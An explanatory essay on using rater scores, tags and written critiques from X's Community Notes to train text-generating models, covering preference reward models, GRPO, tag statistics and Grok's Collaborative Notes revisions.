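# Rater tags and written critiques as training signal for text-generating models

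## Scores, tags and written critiques: the background

Companies that build language models depend on people, called raters, to judge the text the models produce. At minimum, a rater gives a verdict, such as a score out of ten or a choice between two answers. Some systems also ask for reasons, and raters either choose tags from a fixed list or write a critique explaining what is wrong and how to fix it. Training has mostly used the verdicts. Reasons take raters longer to give and are harder for developers to use, so it matters whether a model can learn anything from them that it could not learn from the verdict or work out by rereading its own text.

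An invented example shows how the kinds of feedback differ. Someone posts on the social network X that the city shut all its libraries last year. An AI system drafts a note to go under the post: "The city closed 3 of its 14 libraries in 2025. The other 11 are open." The note also links to the city's list of branches, because X requires a source in every note. X limits notes to 280 characters. Four raters notice that the note is out of date, as one of the three closed branches reopened in March.

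One rater marks the note "not helpful". *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), a study of six kinds of feedback, defines a rating as a mapping from the thing judged to a value in a set, such as the numbers 1 to 10. A developer who sees only this rating cannot tell whether the rater objected to a figure, the link or the tone, or agreed with the post.

Another rater adds the tag "Incorrect information", so the problem is probably a factual error. But the note states how many branches the city has, how many closed, when they closed and how many remain, and the tag doesn't show which of these is wrong.

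The rater who takes the most trouble writes a critique: "Elm Street reopened in March, so 12 are open now. Link the council's March notice instead." This locates the error and gives the right number and a source to check it against. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly say that written feedback can locate an error, name a constraint that the text broke or suggest a fix. But the rater has not written the new sentence or indicated whether the corrected note would be good enough to show. Critiques can also be wrong, so someone has to check the claim about Elm Street.

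The remaining rater gives no explanation and edits the note to read "12 of the city's 14 libraries are open." The edit provides the preferred wording but not the reason for it. It corrected a number, removed the mention of closures and made the note shorter. A model trained on the edited version might learn to check whether closed branches have reopened, or it might only learn to write shorter notes.

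Song and colleagues place written feedback between a bare score and a full demonstration of the right answer. It gives more information than a score and takes less work to produce than a demonstration. An edit is closer to a demonstration.

### How a model learns from verdicts

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rater first sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Raters are asked to compare answers because people often find this easier than assigning a number, and do it more reliably, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning.

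Developers then fit a reward model, a second model that reads a text and outputs a number, its reward. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two texts, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible, which amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward. Adding ten to every reward would not change the predictions, so a reward of 4.2 is meaningful only relative to other rewards.

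In the last stage, the reward model replaces the raters. It scores answers written by the model in training, called the policy, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of feedback in words, that a 2022 model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained this way, outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A later variant, direct preference optimisation, trains the policy directly on the raters' pairwise comparisons, without a separate reward model.

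A preference label records only which of two texts the rater preferred, however long the texts are and however carefully the rater read them. It carries at most one bit of information, and it carries a full bit only if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. If an observer could already have predicted the choice with 90% confidence, the label carries about 0.47 bits. Song and colleagues call this source of learning "unreasonably uninformative", given how well training on it has worked.

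A choice between two texts carries at most one bit, and how much of that bit concerns their quality depends on how closely the rater looked. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models a choice as the true difference in quality multiplied by an attention factor, plus any default leaning, for instance towards the more familiar format. With no attention and no leaning, the rater chooses at random with even odds, so the label has a full bit of randomness but no information about the texts. An even split among raters can therefore mean that the texts are about equally good ("hard because close") or that one has a serious flaw that takes effort to find ("hard because hidden"). A standard reward model treats both cases as a near tie. Xing proves that choices alone cannot separate a small difference in quality from weak attention, so collecting more labels does not tell the two cases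 apart. Even if a developer knew how closely raters were looking and wanted only to settle which text is better, halving an already weak attention would roughly quadruple the number of comparisons needed.

Uneven attention can make a reward model rank items wrongly even when the majority of raters chooses correctly in every pair. In an example of Xing's, A is better than B and B is better than C, but raters attend much more closely when they compare B with C. B therefore wins that comparison by a wide margin, and the fitted reward model puts B above A.

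It is less clear how often this happens with real raters. Xing looked for it in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models. After filtering, 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models remained. Cyclic patterns, which no single set of scores can reproduce, made up 4.2% of the variation, compared with about 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone. Fitting the votes with a single set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison, and Xing grants that pooling different raters and prompts could also create cycles. For ranking whole models, the misfit seems real but small. These votes cannot show how large the misfit is for a single text with a well-hidden error, where a written reason might help most.

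### Group-relative policy optimisation

Song and colleagues use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm for the last stage of training, as the baseline for training on written feedback. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) credits the algorithm to a 2024 paper by Shao and colleagues. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, and each answer receives a reward. To compute an answer's advantage, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

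Suppose the policy writes four notes on the library post, and one earns a reward of 1 while the others get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the good note has an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. The rewards here are 0 or 1, but a reward can be any single number, including the output of a reward model (*SCOPE-RL*, 2026).

If all four notes get the same reward, whether they are all good or all bad, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) stresses that the rewards may be valid when this happens, and that the usual measures of training progress can look stable. This can happen often on hard tasks. A policy that succeeds in 5% of its attempts will fail all eight attempts in a group about two times in three.

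*EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several workarounds for groups whose rewards are all the same, including drawing new groups until the rewards differ and skipping prompts that are predicted to be uninformative. Skipping prompts saves computation, and redrawing gives each update something to learn from, but neither uses the information in the failures. If raters reject all four library notes, one for a wrong number, one for a dead link and two for sarcasm, all four rewards are zero, although written critiques would show that the notes need three different repairs.

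### Community Notes

Community Notes, the system on X that the library example borrows from, is the largest real setting in which people rate, tag and comment on machine-written text. It began as a pilot in January 2021. Volunteers, called contributors, write short notes that add context to posts, and they rate one another's notes. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026), a contributor needs at least six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and no record of breaking the platform's rules.

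A contributor rates a note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and may attach tags to explain the rating, such as "Incorrect information" or "Argumentative or biased language" (Li, De and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*). An algorithm, whose code and data are public, uses the ratings to give the note one of three statuses. If the status is "Currently Rated Helpful", X shows the note under the post to everyone. The other two are "Currently Rated Not Helpful" and "Needs More Ratings", which applies when raters have not reached a verdict.

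Most notes never get a verdict. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system at SpaceXAI, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a note effectively needs about ten ratings to be marked Helpful and about five to be marked Not Helpful. Among human-written notes that had at least ten ratings or had already reached a verdict, 10.4% were Helpful and 9.0% Not Helpful. The rest, about four in five, were undecided despite having ten ratings or more. This makes the status awkward to use as a training reward, because a whole group of notes would often get the same value.

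Each note's status is based on a finer measure, a helpfulness score, which is not the average of the note's ratings. A statistical model uses past ratings to work out which contributors tend to agree with one another, and gives each contributor a number, the rater factor, for their position on the main axis of disagreement. This axis turns out to track left and right, although X does not ask contributors about their politics to calculate it. The model then explains as much of a note's ratings as it can by how generous its raters usually are and whether the note suits their side. Only the remaining approval counts towards the score. A note that forty contributors on one side praise and the other side rejects can therefore get a low score, while a note with fewer ratings can do well if contributors at both ends of the axis approve of it.

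On September 2, 2025, Community Notes admitted its first AI writer. Anyone can now run a program that proposes notes if its early submissions pass quality checks. X marks these notes as AI-generated on the form that raters see. Ratings still come only from people, so AI-written notes need approval from the same contributors as human-written ones. By June 2026, a single AI writer built by Miller and colleagues was producing 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached Helpful status.

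Free-text critiques came later. Li and colleagues proposed them in 2025, with the sample comment "The note resonates with my experience, though the cited statistic feels outdated". In February 2026 X launched Collaborative Notes, a feature in which an AI drafts a note and rewrites it in response to contributors' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studies this feature.

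### Three uses for a critique

Once a rater has written that Elm Street reopened in March, a developer can do three quite different things with the comment.

The most direct way to use a written critique is to give it to the model along with the library note and ask for a revision. This improves the note but leaves the model unchanged, so the model's next note, perhaps on hospital closures, may rest on an equally outdated list. Tayal and colleagues draw their main distinction between feedback that changes one output and feedback that changes the model.

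A developer who wants to change the model can turn the comment into a reward. A note that drew a complaint about a wrong figure scores lower than one that did not, or a reward model learns from critiques to predict which notes raters will reject. Both approaches fit the training methods described above with little change, but the policy receives only a number, which leaves out details such as Elm Street. Tayal and colleagues arrange training methods along a "compression spectrum", from those that keep the whole critique to those that reduce it to a single value.

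The least compressed methods train on the words of the critique themselves. Song and colleagues try this in two ways. In one, the model revises its answer after reading the critique, then is trained to produce the better answer on the first attempt, without the critique. In the other, the model learns to predict the critique. Both keep far more of what the rater wrote, including any mistakes. Tayal and colleagues warn that a model trained with critiques in view may learn to follow them even when they are incorrect. For example, if Elm Street never reopened, a model that followed the rater's comment would introduce an error into a correct note.

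## What tags tell a model that a score does not

Ticking a tag takes a rater hardly longer than giving a rating, and a program can count tags without interpreting prose. But raters can only choose from the list they are given, so what a model can learn from tags depends first on what the list contains.

### The tags on Community Notes

On Community Notes, raters who mark a note "helpful" can choose from six tags, those who mark it "not helpful" can choose from ten others, and those who mark it "somewhat helpful" can choose from both lists. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) gives figures for all sixteen tags, which the table groups by subject.

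| Subject | Helpful tags | Unhelpful tags | What the unhelpful tags suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and content | Addresses claim; Important context | Incorrect information; Missing key points | Recheck the facts, or find what is missing |
| Sourcing | Good sources | Missing or unreliable sources; Irrelevant sources | Find a better link |
| Tone | Unbiased language | Argumentative or biased language; Opinion or speculation | Reword, or cut what the source doesn't support |
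| Clarity | Clear | Hard to understand | Simplify |
| Whether the note belongs there at all | (none) | Note not needed; Spam, harassment or abuse | Withdraw the note |
| Anything else | Other | Other | Nothing in particular |

The tags on sourcing, tone and clarity suggest a fix that a model can try straight away. With "Incorrect information" and "Missing key points", the model must first find the problem. That is quick on X, since a model with web access could recheck every figure in the library note, but the same tag would be much less useful on a twenty-page report.

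When raters tag a note as not needed, they are judging the earlier decision to write about the post at all, which no rewording can fix. A score combines that judgment with their judgment of the writing. Suppose an AI writer adds a polite, accurate, well-sourced correction to a joke, and raters reject it. If the developer uses the rating as a reward, training makes that kind of wording less likely, although the wording was fine. With the tag, the developer can correct the part of the system that chooses posts and leave the writing alone.

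Raters can tag a note as wrong, but no helpful tag lets them confirm that they checked it and found it accurate. An account of the rating criteria given to a Canadian parliamentary committee, in a transcript on openparliament.ca, says that notes should cite high-quality sources, address the post's claim, be easy to understand and use neutral language, but it doesn't mention accuracy either. A model trained only to maximize helpful tags would therefore learn about truth indirectly, through sources and context.

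### An illustration in bits

Suppose a rejected note has exactly one of four equally likely faults: a wrong fact, a bad source, a hostile tone or confusing wording. If each fault is equally likely to provoke a "not helpful" rating, the rating alone doesn't help identify which one the note has. A tag that correctly names the fault would add 2 bits of information, equivalent to the answers to two yes-or-no questions.

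Now suppose the rater adds a tag that is right 80% of the time, with the errors spread evenly over the other three faults. The remaining uncertainty is

−0.8 × log₂(0.8) − 0.2 × log₂(0.2/3) ≈ 1.04 bits,

so the tag removes about 0.96 of the 2 bits. That is nearly as much as the most a choice between two texts can carry, and all of it concerns what to fix.

The benefit falls quickly as raters get careless. A tag that is right half the time removes only about 0.21 bits of uncertainty, and one that is right a quarter of the time removes none. When two raters who are each right 80% of the time independently choose the same tag, the chance that they are correct rises to about 98%, but it stays at 80% if the second rater copied the first.

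### What raters tick on AI-written notes

Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post users had flagged, one language model searched the web and X for evidence. A second model decided whether a note was warranted and, if so, wrote it. It declined to write notes on 29.0% of the posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and on 6.9% for lack of evidence. The writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and all these notes together received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

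Timing makes it hard to compare how the AI and human notes fared. X offers a post to AI writers only after enough users have flagged it, while a person can write a note immediately. On the 814 posts that had both kinds, 66.0% of the human notes came before the AI note. Human notes collected a median of 51 ratings and AI notes 22. The scoring algorithm pulls every note's score towards zero with a fixed strength, which affects notes with few ratings more. A late note can therefore score lower than an equally good early one. In the raw outcomes, 13.07% of the AI notes reached Helpful status against 18.02% of the human notes, but only 1.12% were rated Not Helpful against 4.13%. Raters may also have read one note before judging the other, and the public data don't show the order.

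To get round this, Li and Bakker first analysed individual ratings, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. They grouped raters by rater factor into left-leaning (below −0.15), neutral and right-leaning (above 0.15). AI notes had a higher average share of helpful ratings in all three groups. The estimated advantage was about 0.10 among neutral raters and nearly the same among left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters.

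Li and Bakker describe this as an advantage across the political spectrum, which seems a little overstated, since most of the gain comes from moderates and the left. They also fitted an equation in which the advantage varies smoothly with the rater factor. By that equation, the advantage falls to zero at a factor of about 0.55 on the right and about −1 on the left, and raters beyond those points prefer human notes.

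A second analysis kept only raters who had rated every note on a post, and recalculated the helpfulness scores from their 13,721 ratings. AI notes averaged significantly higher than human notes (0.21 versus 0.18), but the number that reached Helpful status did not differ significantly. Li and Bakker also compared pairs of ratings that the same rater gave to an AI note and a human note on the same post. The rater preferred the AI note in 15.8% of pairs and the human note in 13.2%, and rated them the same in the other 71.0%.

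So in most of these pairs, the ratings provide no signal for training a model to imitate one note rather than the other, but tags can still distinguish the two. For the table below, Li and Bakker calculated the rate of each tag within each note, then averaged over posts that had both kinds of note so that heavily rated notes would not dominate. Rates for helpful tags are shares of "helpful" and "somewhat helpful" ratings, and rates for unhelpful tags are shares of "not helpful" and "somewhat helpful" ratings.

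| Tag | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| Clear | 64.9% | 64.9% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Missing key points | 38.4% | 39.0% |
| Incorrect information | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Opinion or speculation | 22.4% | 26.7% |
| Missing or unreliable sources | 21.8% | 26.5% |
| Argumentative or biased language | 15.4% | 22.3% |
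| Other (unhelpful) | 14.4% | 9.2% |

The differences are statistically significant except for "Clear", "Missing key points" and "Incorrect information", which could easily be chance. When raters disliked a note, they complained less about tone and sources if an AI wrote it than if a human did, and about as often about facts. They complained much more often that the AI note wasn't needed. Li and Bakker found that this often happened when the AI took a joke, satire or a personal opinion literally.

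*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, found the same pattern on a larger scale. Purnell counted the reasons raters gave for rejecting notes between September 2025 and March 2026, when 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes and people wrote 392,451. The most common complaint about AI notes was "Note not needed", which appeared on 50.6% of their "not helpful" ratings, compared with 42.4% for human notes. "Argumentative or biased language" appeared on 21.2% for AI notes and 33.3% for human notes. "Incorrect information" was about equally common for both, at 31.9% and 31.6%. The AI and human notes were on different posts, so some of the gaps may reflect the choice of topics.

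These percentages make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because AI notes get fewer "not helpful" ratings (31.8% of all their ratings, against 35.3% for human notes). As a share of all ratings, the complaint that a note isn't needed is about equally common for AI notes (16%) and human notes (15%), while complaints about argumentative or biased language fall from about 12% for human notes to 7% for AI notes. On Purnell's numbers, AI writers have a better tone than people but are no better at judging when a note is needed. Li and Bakker found a wider gap in "not needed" complaints when comparing notes on the same posts, so I would not dismiss the weakness altogether.

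Purnell's examples of rejected AI notes are mostly accurate but irrelevant to the posts they were attached to. One correctly identified where a meme character came from, but the post was only a pop-culture joke. Another established that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about the discussion there. Raters ticked "Note not needed" on AI notes 277,282 times. Assuming a minute and a half per rating, Purnell estimates that this took about 6,900 hours of volunteers' time. A developer can act on this complaint. Purnell cites one who improved an AI writer by giving it a stronger filter for satire and rhetorical questions.

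### A classifier trained on tags

Developers can also use tags to train a model that screens notes before raters see them. X uses one called ClaimOpinion, which predicts whether raters will find that a note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. According to Miller and colleagues, X built it by training DistilRoBERTa, a small language model that processes text but does not generate it, to predict the tags and eventual status of past notes.

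New AI writers have to pass a ClaimOpinion check before raters see their notes. X scores a writer's 50 most recent submissions and compares them with notes that reached Helpful status. At least 30% must score above the 20th percentile of those Helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile. This is a low bar, since a typical batch of Helpful notes would have 80% above the 20th percentile and 5% below the 5th. Of 65 accounts that began the admission process, 5 failed the ClaimOpinion check. Another 13 never submitted the required 50 notes, and 15 passed but never published anything. A separate classifier, also trained on notes and tags, screens for harassment and abuse.

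Developers can use the same model to improve their drafts, because X lets them have a note evaluated before they submit it. Li and Bakker made it the last check in their own AI note writer, so their AI notes had passed a filter for opinionated phrasing before raters saw them. Raters gave these notes fewer tags for opinion and bias. The filter may have caused part of that difference, but Li and Bakker had no unfiltered AI notes to compare.

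ClaimOpinion's weakness is that it judges a note's wording without searching for evidence. The library note is neutral and answers the post directly, so it would probably score well. Nothing in its wording would reveal that Elm Street had reopened, so X still depends on a rater who knows this.

Tags also reach AI writers after publication. X's developer documentation page *Search Community Notes Written* includes counts of each tag, split by the raters' viewpoint. The largest AI writer uses incoming ratings to decide which of its notes to delete.

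### What the list leaves out

Tags are optional, but raters in Li and Bakker's data added at least one to 88.1% of ratings, a high rate for voluntary work. If tags were missing at random, the 0.96 bits in the illustration would fall to about 0.85 bits per rating. But the raters who skip tags may also be the ones who looked least closely, in which case the tags are not missing at random.

The list of tags is a bigger constraint, and X has changed it over the years. The change log in *Download Data*, from when Community Notes was still called Birdwatch, shows that the designers dropped a tag for outdated notes. That tag would have fitted the library note exactly. Raters today have to choose "Incorrect information", which also covers invented figures and misread sources. The designers also added "Note not needed", which gave raters a tag for what is now the most common complaint about AI notes.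 And they split a single tag for opinion, speculation or bias, so raters can now object to guesswork without calling the writer partisan.

The higher rate of "Other" on AI notes, 14.4% against 9.2%, suggests that raters have objections to them that the current list of tags doesn't cover, but the tag can't show what those objections are. X labels AI notes, so some raters may object just because a machine wrote them.

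Tying the tags to the rating also loses information. A rater who likes a note but thinks its link is poor must lower the rating to "somewhat helpful" to tick "Missing or unreliable sources". Purnell found that only 2.3% of ratings on AI notes and 1.9% on human notes were "somewhat helpful", so nearly every rating comes with praise alone or criticism alone. The model therefore rarely learns how to improve a note that people already like.

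### Reasons chosen after the verdict

Because the rating comes first, raters may decide whether they like a note and then tick the tags that support that decision. An overall impression can change how people judge particular qualities, which psychologists call the halo effect. Nisbett and Wilson tested this in *The Halo Effect* (1977) by showing students one of two filmed interviews with the same lecturer, who spoke with a European accent and was warm in one film and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version found the lecturer's accent and appearance appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students were unaware of this influence, and those who saw the cold version thought the accent had lowered their overall opinion of the lecturer.

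Neither Li and Bakker nor Purnell tested for this on X, but their figures offer some clues. Li and Bakker's tag rates imply that raters tick, on average, about 3.2 of the six helpful tags when they rate an AI note favourably and 2.0 of the ten unhelpful tags when they rate one unfavourably. Good notes may be good in several ways at once, but a halo effect would also lead raters to tick many helpful tags. Either way, a single unhelpful tag probably distinguishes one note from another better than a single helpful tag does.

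There is some reason to doubt the clarity tags. Li and Bakker's AI notes were longer than the human ones (35.8 words on average against 26.9) and harder to read, by about two and a half school grades on a standard formula. Yet raters ticked "Clear" equally often for both. Raters may use the tag as general praise, or the formula, which only measures the length of words and sentences, may pick up a difference that doesn't bother people who read notes regularly.

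The sourcing tags look more trustworthy. Li and Bakker compared the websites cited in the notes with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades news sites. The AI's sources averaged 3.48 for factual reporting on a scale from 0 to 5, and the human writers' sources averaged 3.21, in line with the tags. The check covered only 57.9% of the AI's links and 38.4% of the human writers' links.

A halo effect alone would also have trouble explaining the overall pattern. Li and Bakker compared tags separately within favourable and unfavourable ratings, so a general liking for AI notes should not have mattered much. Among the unfavourable ratings, complaints about bias were less common for AI notes, but complaints that the note wasn't needed were more common. Raters seem to distinguish between faults, at least on average. They might still be relying on stereotypes, because AI notes are labelled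 and people may expect a machine to be neutral and bad at jokes. An experiment could settle much of this by planting one known fault in each note, hiding who wrote the notes, and counting how often raters choose the matching tag.

X gives raters more reason to care about the verdict than about the tags. According to Community Notes' *Contributor Scores*, the system gives more weight to contributors who are good at identifying which notes people with different points of view will find helpful. A hurried rater can do well on that measure and still choose tags carelessly.

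### Error labels in training

Language model researchers have used more exact tags, which record where a fault is as well as what it is. The best-known early example is *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, by Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023). Their annotators marked the passages that contained errors in long answers to questions and assigned each error to a category. The researchers then trained three reward models. The first penalised irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent passages, the second penalised sentences with false or unverifiable facts, and the third scored the whole answer for completeness.

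The policy received these rewards at different points in the text instead of a single number at the end. On the library note, such a label could mark only the sentence about the other 11 branches, and training would not penalize the sentence about the closures in 2025, which is still true. Wu and colleagues found that their method did better than preference training in both automatic and human evaluation. They could also change the policy's behaviour by changing how much each reward counted.

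Somebody has to choose those weights, and the choice affects what the policy learns. The discussion of GRPO used four rejected library notes: one had a wrong number, one had a dead link and two were sarcastic. Each received a reward of 0, so the policy learned nothing from them. Suppose a developer instead uses the tags to subtract 1 for a wrong number, 0.5 for a dead link and 0.25 for sarcasm. The advantages are then about −1.63 for the wrong number, 0 for the dead link and 0.82 for each sarcastic note. The policy can now learn from the group, but part of what it learns is to be sarcastic, because sarcasm had the smallest penalty. It would need some good notes in later groups to unlearn this.

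Later work has mostly tried to get the same detail with less human labour. In *RLHF-V* (2024), Yu and colleagues asked people to correct the false passages in a model's descriptions of images. Training on about 1,400 corrected examples cut the model's rate of invented details by 34.8%. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (2024), Ramos and colleagues used a model instead of human annotators to find translation errors and grade their severity, then turned the grades into rewards for individual words.

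Another approach replaces the fixed list with one written for each task. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues (2025) gave a model criteria for each prompt, had it check answers against them and used the result as the reward. A rubric for the library note could require the note to give the number of branches open today, a requirement no tag on X can express. But whoever writes the rubric has to think of that requirement beforehand, and the rater who knew about Elm Street only thought of it after reading the note.

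## What written suggestions contain and which ones improve a text

Written suggestions can include details that no tag covers and no rubric writer thought of, such as the reopening of Elm Street. They can also include insults, complaints about AI and claims that nobody can check. De and colleagues collected the suggestions contributors wrote during the first three months of Collaborative Notes, then traced which ones the AI used and whether the notes scored better afterwards.

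### From draft to rewrite

A Collaborative Note begins when an experienced contributor asks for a note on a post. At launch, X limited these requests to "top writers", according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026). Top writers are contributors whose own notes have often turned out helpful. After a request, X's language model, Grok, reads the post, the comments, any images or video and any existing notes, checks sources and writes a draft. Automatic filters reject drafts that are not in English, contain spam, read oddly or are flagged as inaccurate by a language model. If a draft is rejected, Grok can try again up to ten times.

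Contributors rate the draft and can also write suggestions. X can calculate the note's helpfulness score after at least five ratings. For a possible rewrite, the system evaluates whether the story has changed, whether to use any of the suggestions, and whether the new wording differs enough to be worth posting. It readily replaces a note rated Not Helpful, but replacing one rated Helpful requires a very strong reason unless that note proves inaccurate. X tells contributors whether it used their suggestions. Each new version counts as a new note and needs its own ratings. A note's status locks after two weeks without a change.

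This loop changes the note but not Grok. Keith Coleman, who oversees Community Notes at X, told Engadget that the feature was also a way to make models smarter through "continuous learning from community feedback". De and colleagues' data cover only the notes, so they can't show whether Grok learned from the feedback.

### What contributors write

By May 5, 2026, Grok had written 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts, a little under two per post. Contributors had given 211,850 pieces of feedback. Nearly all were plain ratings, and only about 10,600, or one in twenty, were written suggestions. Most ratings in Li and Bakker's data came with a tag, so people are evidently far more willing to choose a tag than to write a suggestion.

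Two of the researchers read 100 random suggestions, agreed on categories and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 label the rest. They compared its labels with their own on a fresh sample of 100 using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When labeling each suggestion's purpose, the model scored 0.78 and 0.85 against the two researchers, who scored 0.88 against each other. The shares below leave out 143 suggestions that were too short or garbled to classify.

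| Purpose of the suggestion | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge a claim in the note | 40.1% | "the full clip shows she talked about Israel" |
| Say whether the note is needed or breaks the program's rules | 21.4% | "Note not needed" |
| Add or request context | 15.7% | A request to explain how net worth differs from cash |
| Criticise a source | 7.3% | "Wikipedia is not a reliable source" |
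| Express a value judgment | 6.7% | "Why are you defending a pedophile?" |
| Object to AI notes as such | 4.8% | "Stop doing AI notes" |
| Edit the wording or layout | 4.1% | A request to put the sources on a new line |

About a third of the suggestions (the second, fifth and sixth rows) aren't meant to improve the note's content or wording. Many of the complaints that a note isn't needed also repeat a point raters can already make with a tag.

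The labelling model had to give each suggestion a single label, which hides some overlap. The critique of the library note contains both a correction to a number and a request for a different link, so it could count as a challenge to a claim or as a criticism of a source.

GPT-5.5 also labelled each suggestion for evidence and for how easily someone could act on it. About 13% of suggestions included a link, and another 38% gave a checkable detail such as a name, date or place. The remaining 48.8% offered nothing to verify, but a suggestion can be good without evidence, such as "put the sources on a new line". Complaints about need, value judgments, objections to AI and edits make up 37% of suggestions. If none of these offered anything to verify, then only about a fifth of the suggestions about facts, context and sources lacked evidence. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since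 some of the suggestions in that 37% will have mentioned a name or a date.

A checkable suggestion can still be false, and De and colleagues did not test whether the suggestions were right. "Elm Street reopened in March" would be labeled checkable even if Elm Street were still shut.

About 41% of suggestions were fairly exact about what the AI should change, 32% identified a problem but not how to fix it, and 27% were of no use for editing. These ease-of-use labels are less reliable than the others, with kappas of 0.64 and 0.61 for agreement with the two researchers. One suggestion in the 41% group was to use more neutral language, with no mention of which words were the problem.

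The people giving this feedback differ from typical contributors. Those who rated Collaborative Notes had cast an average of 936 ratings each, compared with 252 for people who rated other notes in the same period, and 83.3% had earned the right to write notes. They were also more concentrated towards the two political ends of the rater factor. Other raters might write different feedback.

### Which suggestions Grok adopts

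X's public code includes a prompt for deciding whether a new version of a note adopts a given suggestion. De and colleagues ran this prompt on Grok 4.20. The model receives the old version, the new version and the suggestion, and outputs "yes", "partially" or "no". It may output "yes" or "partially" only if the note changed in a way specifically proposed in the suggestion, and it must output "no" if the case is unclear. The researchers report adoption rates for 7,004 suggestions, presumably those for which a later version of the note exists.

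Grok adopted 37.7% of the source critiques and 31.3% of the edits, but only 4% of the objections to AI and 1.2% of the value judgments. It adopted specific instructions much more often than vague reactions, and suggestions with links or checkable details more often than those without. These differences are unsurprising, since a rater who asks for a Wikipedia link to be replaced specifies what to change, while one who asks why the note defends a criminal does not.

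The next version rarely incorporated comments about whether a note was needed, either. Rewording can't fix an unneeded note, so the low rate reflects a limit of the revision loop at least as much as the comments' value.

The strict instructions help prevent raters from getting too much credit, but the judge can detect only that the note changed as a rater asked, not why. Suppose Grok searches again before rewriting the library note, finds the council's March notice on its own, and changes 11 open branches to 12. The judge would count the rater's suggestion about Elm Street as adopted even if Grok had never read it. De and colleagues checked the category labels against human readers but report no such check for the adoption judgments, in which one copy of Grok assesses the work of another.

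### Which adopted suggestions go with higher scores

To find out which suggestions help, De and colleagues looked at what happened to a note's helpfulness score from one version to the next. They fitted an equation of this form:

change in score = a + b₁ × (challenge adopted) + b₂ × (context adopted) + … + c × (previous score) + d × (number of suggestions) + error

Each bracketed term for a suggestion type is 1 if Grok adopted at least one suggestion of that type and 0 otherwise. The coefficient b₁ is the extra change in score associated with adopting a challenge, among rewrites with the same values for all other terms. Further terms indicate whether any suggestion was checkable or easy to act on. The researchers dropped types that occurred in fewer than 20 rewrites.

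Three types of suggestion were associated with clearly larger gains: comments on need or policy (+0.086), challenges to a claim (+0.085) and edits (+0.081). For comparison, the AI notes in Li and Bakker's study scored about 0.03 higher than human notes when the same people had rated both. Suggestions that added context or critiqued sources also had positive coefficients, but chance could easily explain them.

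Grok readily adopts source critiques, which show no clear gain, but seldom adopts comments on need or policy, which show one of the largest gains. It also readily adopts edits and challenges to a claim, and both show gains. De and colleagues name challenges to a claim among the types that Grok is most likely to adopt.

One possible reason is that the score measures approval across the political divide, which a better source may not raise much. Replacing Wikipedia with an official document makes a note easier to trust and perhaps more accurate, but a rater who thinks the post was a joke will still reject the note. If accuracy is the goal, Grok's source corrections may be worthwhile even when they don't change the score.

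The policy comments that Grok adopted are probably also unrepresentative. Each must have contained a request other than dropping the note, or a reason that Grok could use. For example, a rater might write that a note is unnecessary because the post is plainly satire, and Grok might then add to the note that the post is satire. The coefficient therefore doesn't show that adopting the thousands of plain "not needed" comments would raise scores.

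The contrast may also be weaker than it looks. De and colleagues did not test whether the coefficient for source critiques is smaller than the one for challenges, and an effect that can't be distinguished from zero could still be as large as one that can. They also tested at least seven features of the suggestions in the equation. If seven features made no difference and the tests were independent, there would be about a 30% chance of at least one passing the usual 5% threshold. The result for challenges has the strongest statistical support of the three, as it passes at 1%.

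Whether an adopted suggestion was checkable or easy to act on made no separate difference to the gain. Raters may still have reason to be specific, because Grok had already skipped most of the vague suggestions, so the adopted ones would not have differed much in specificity.

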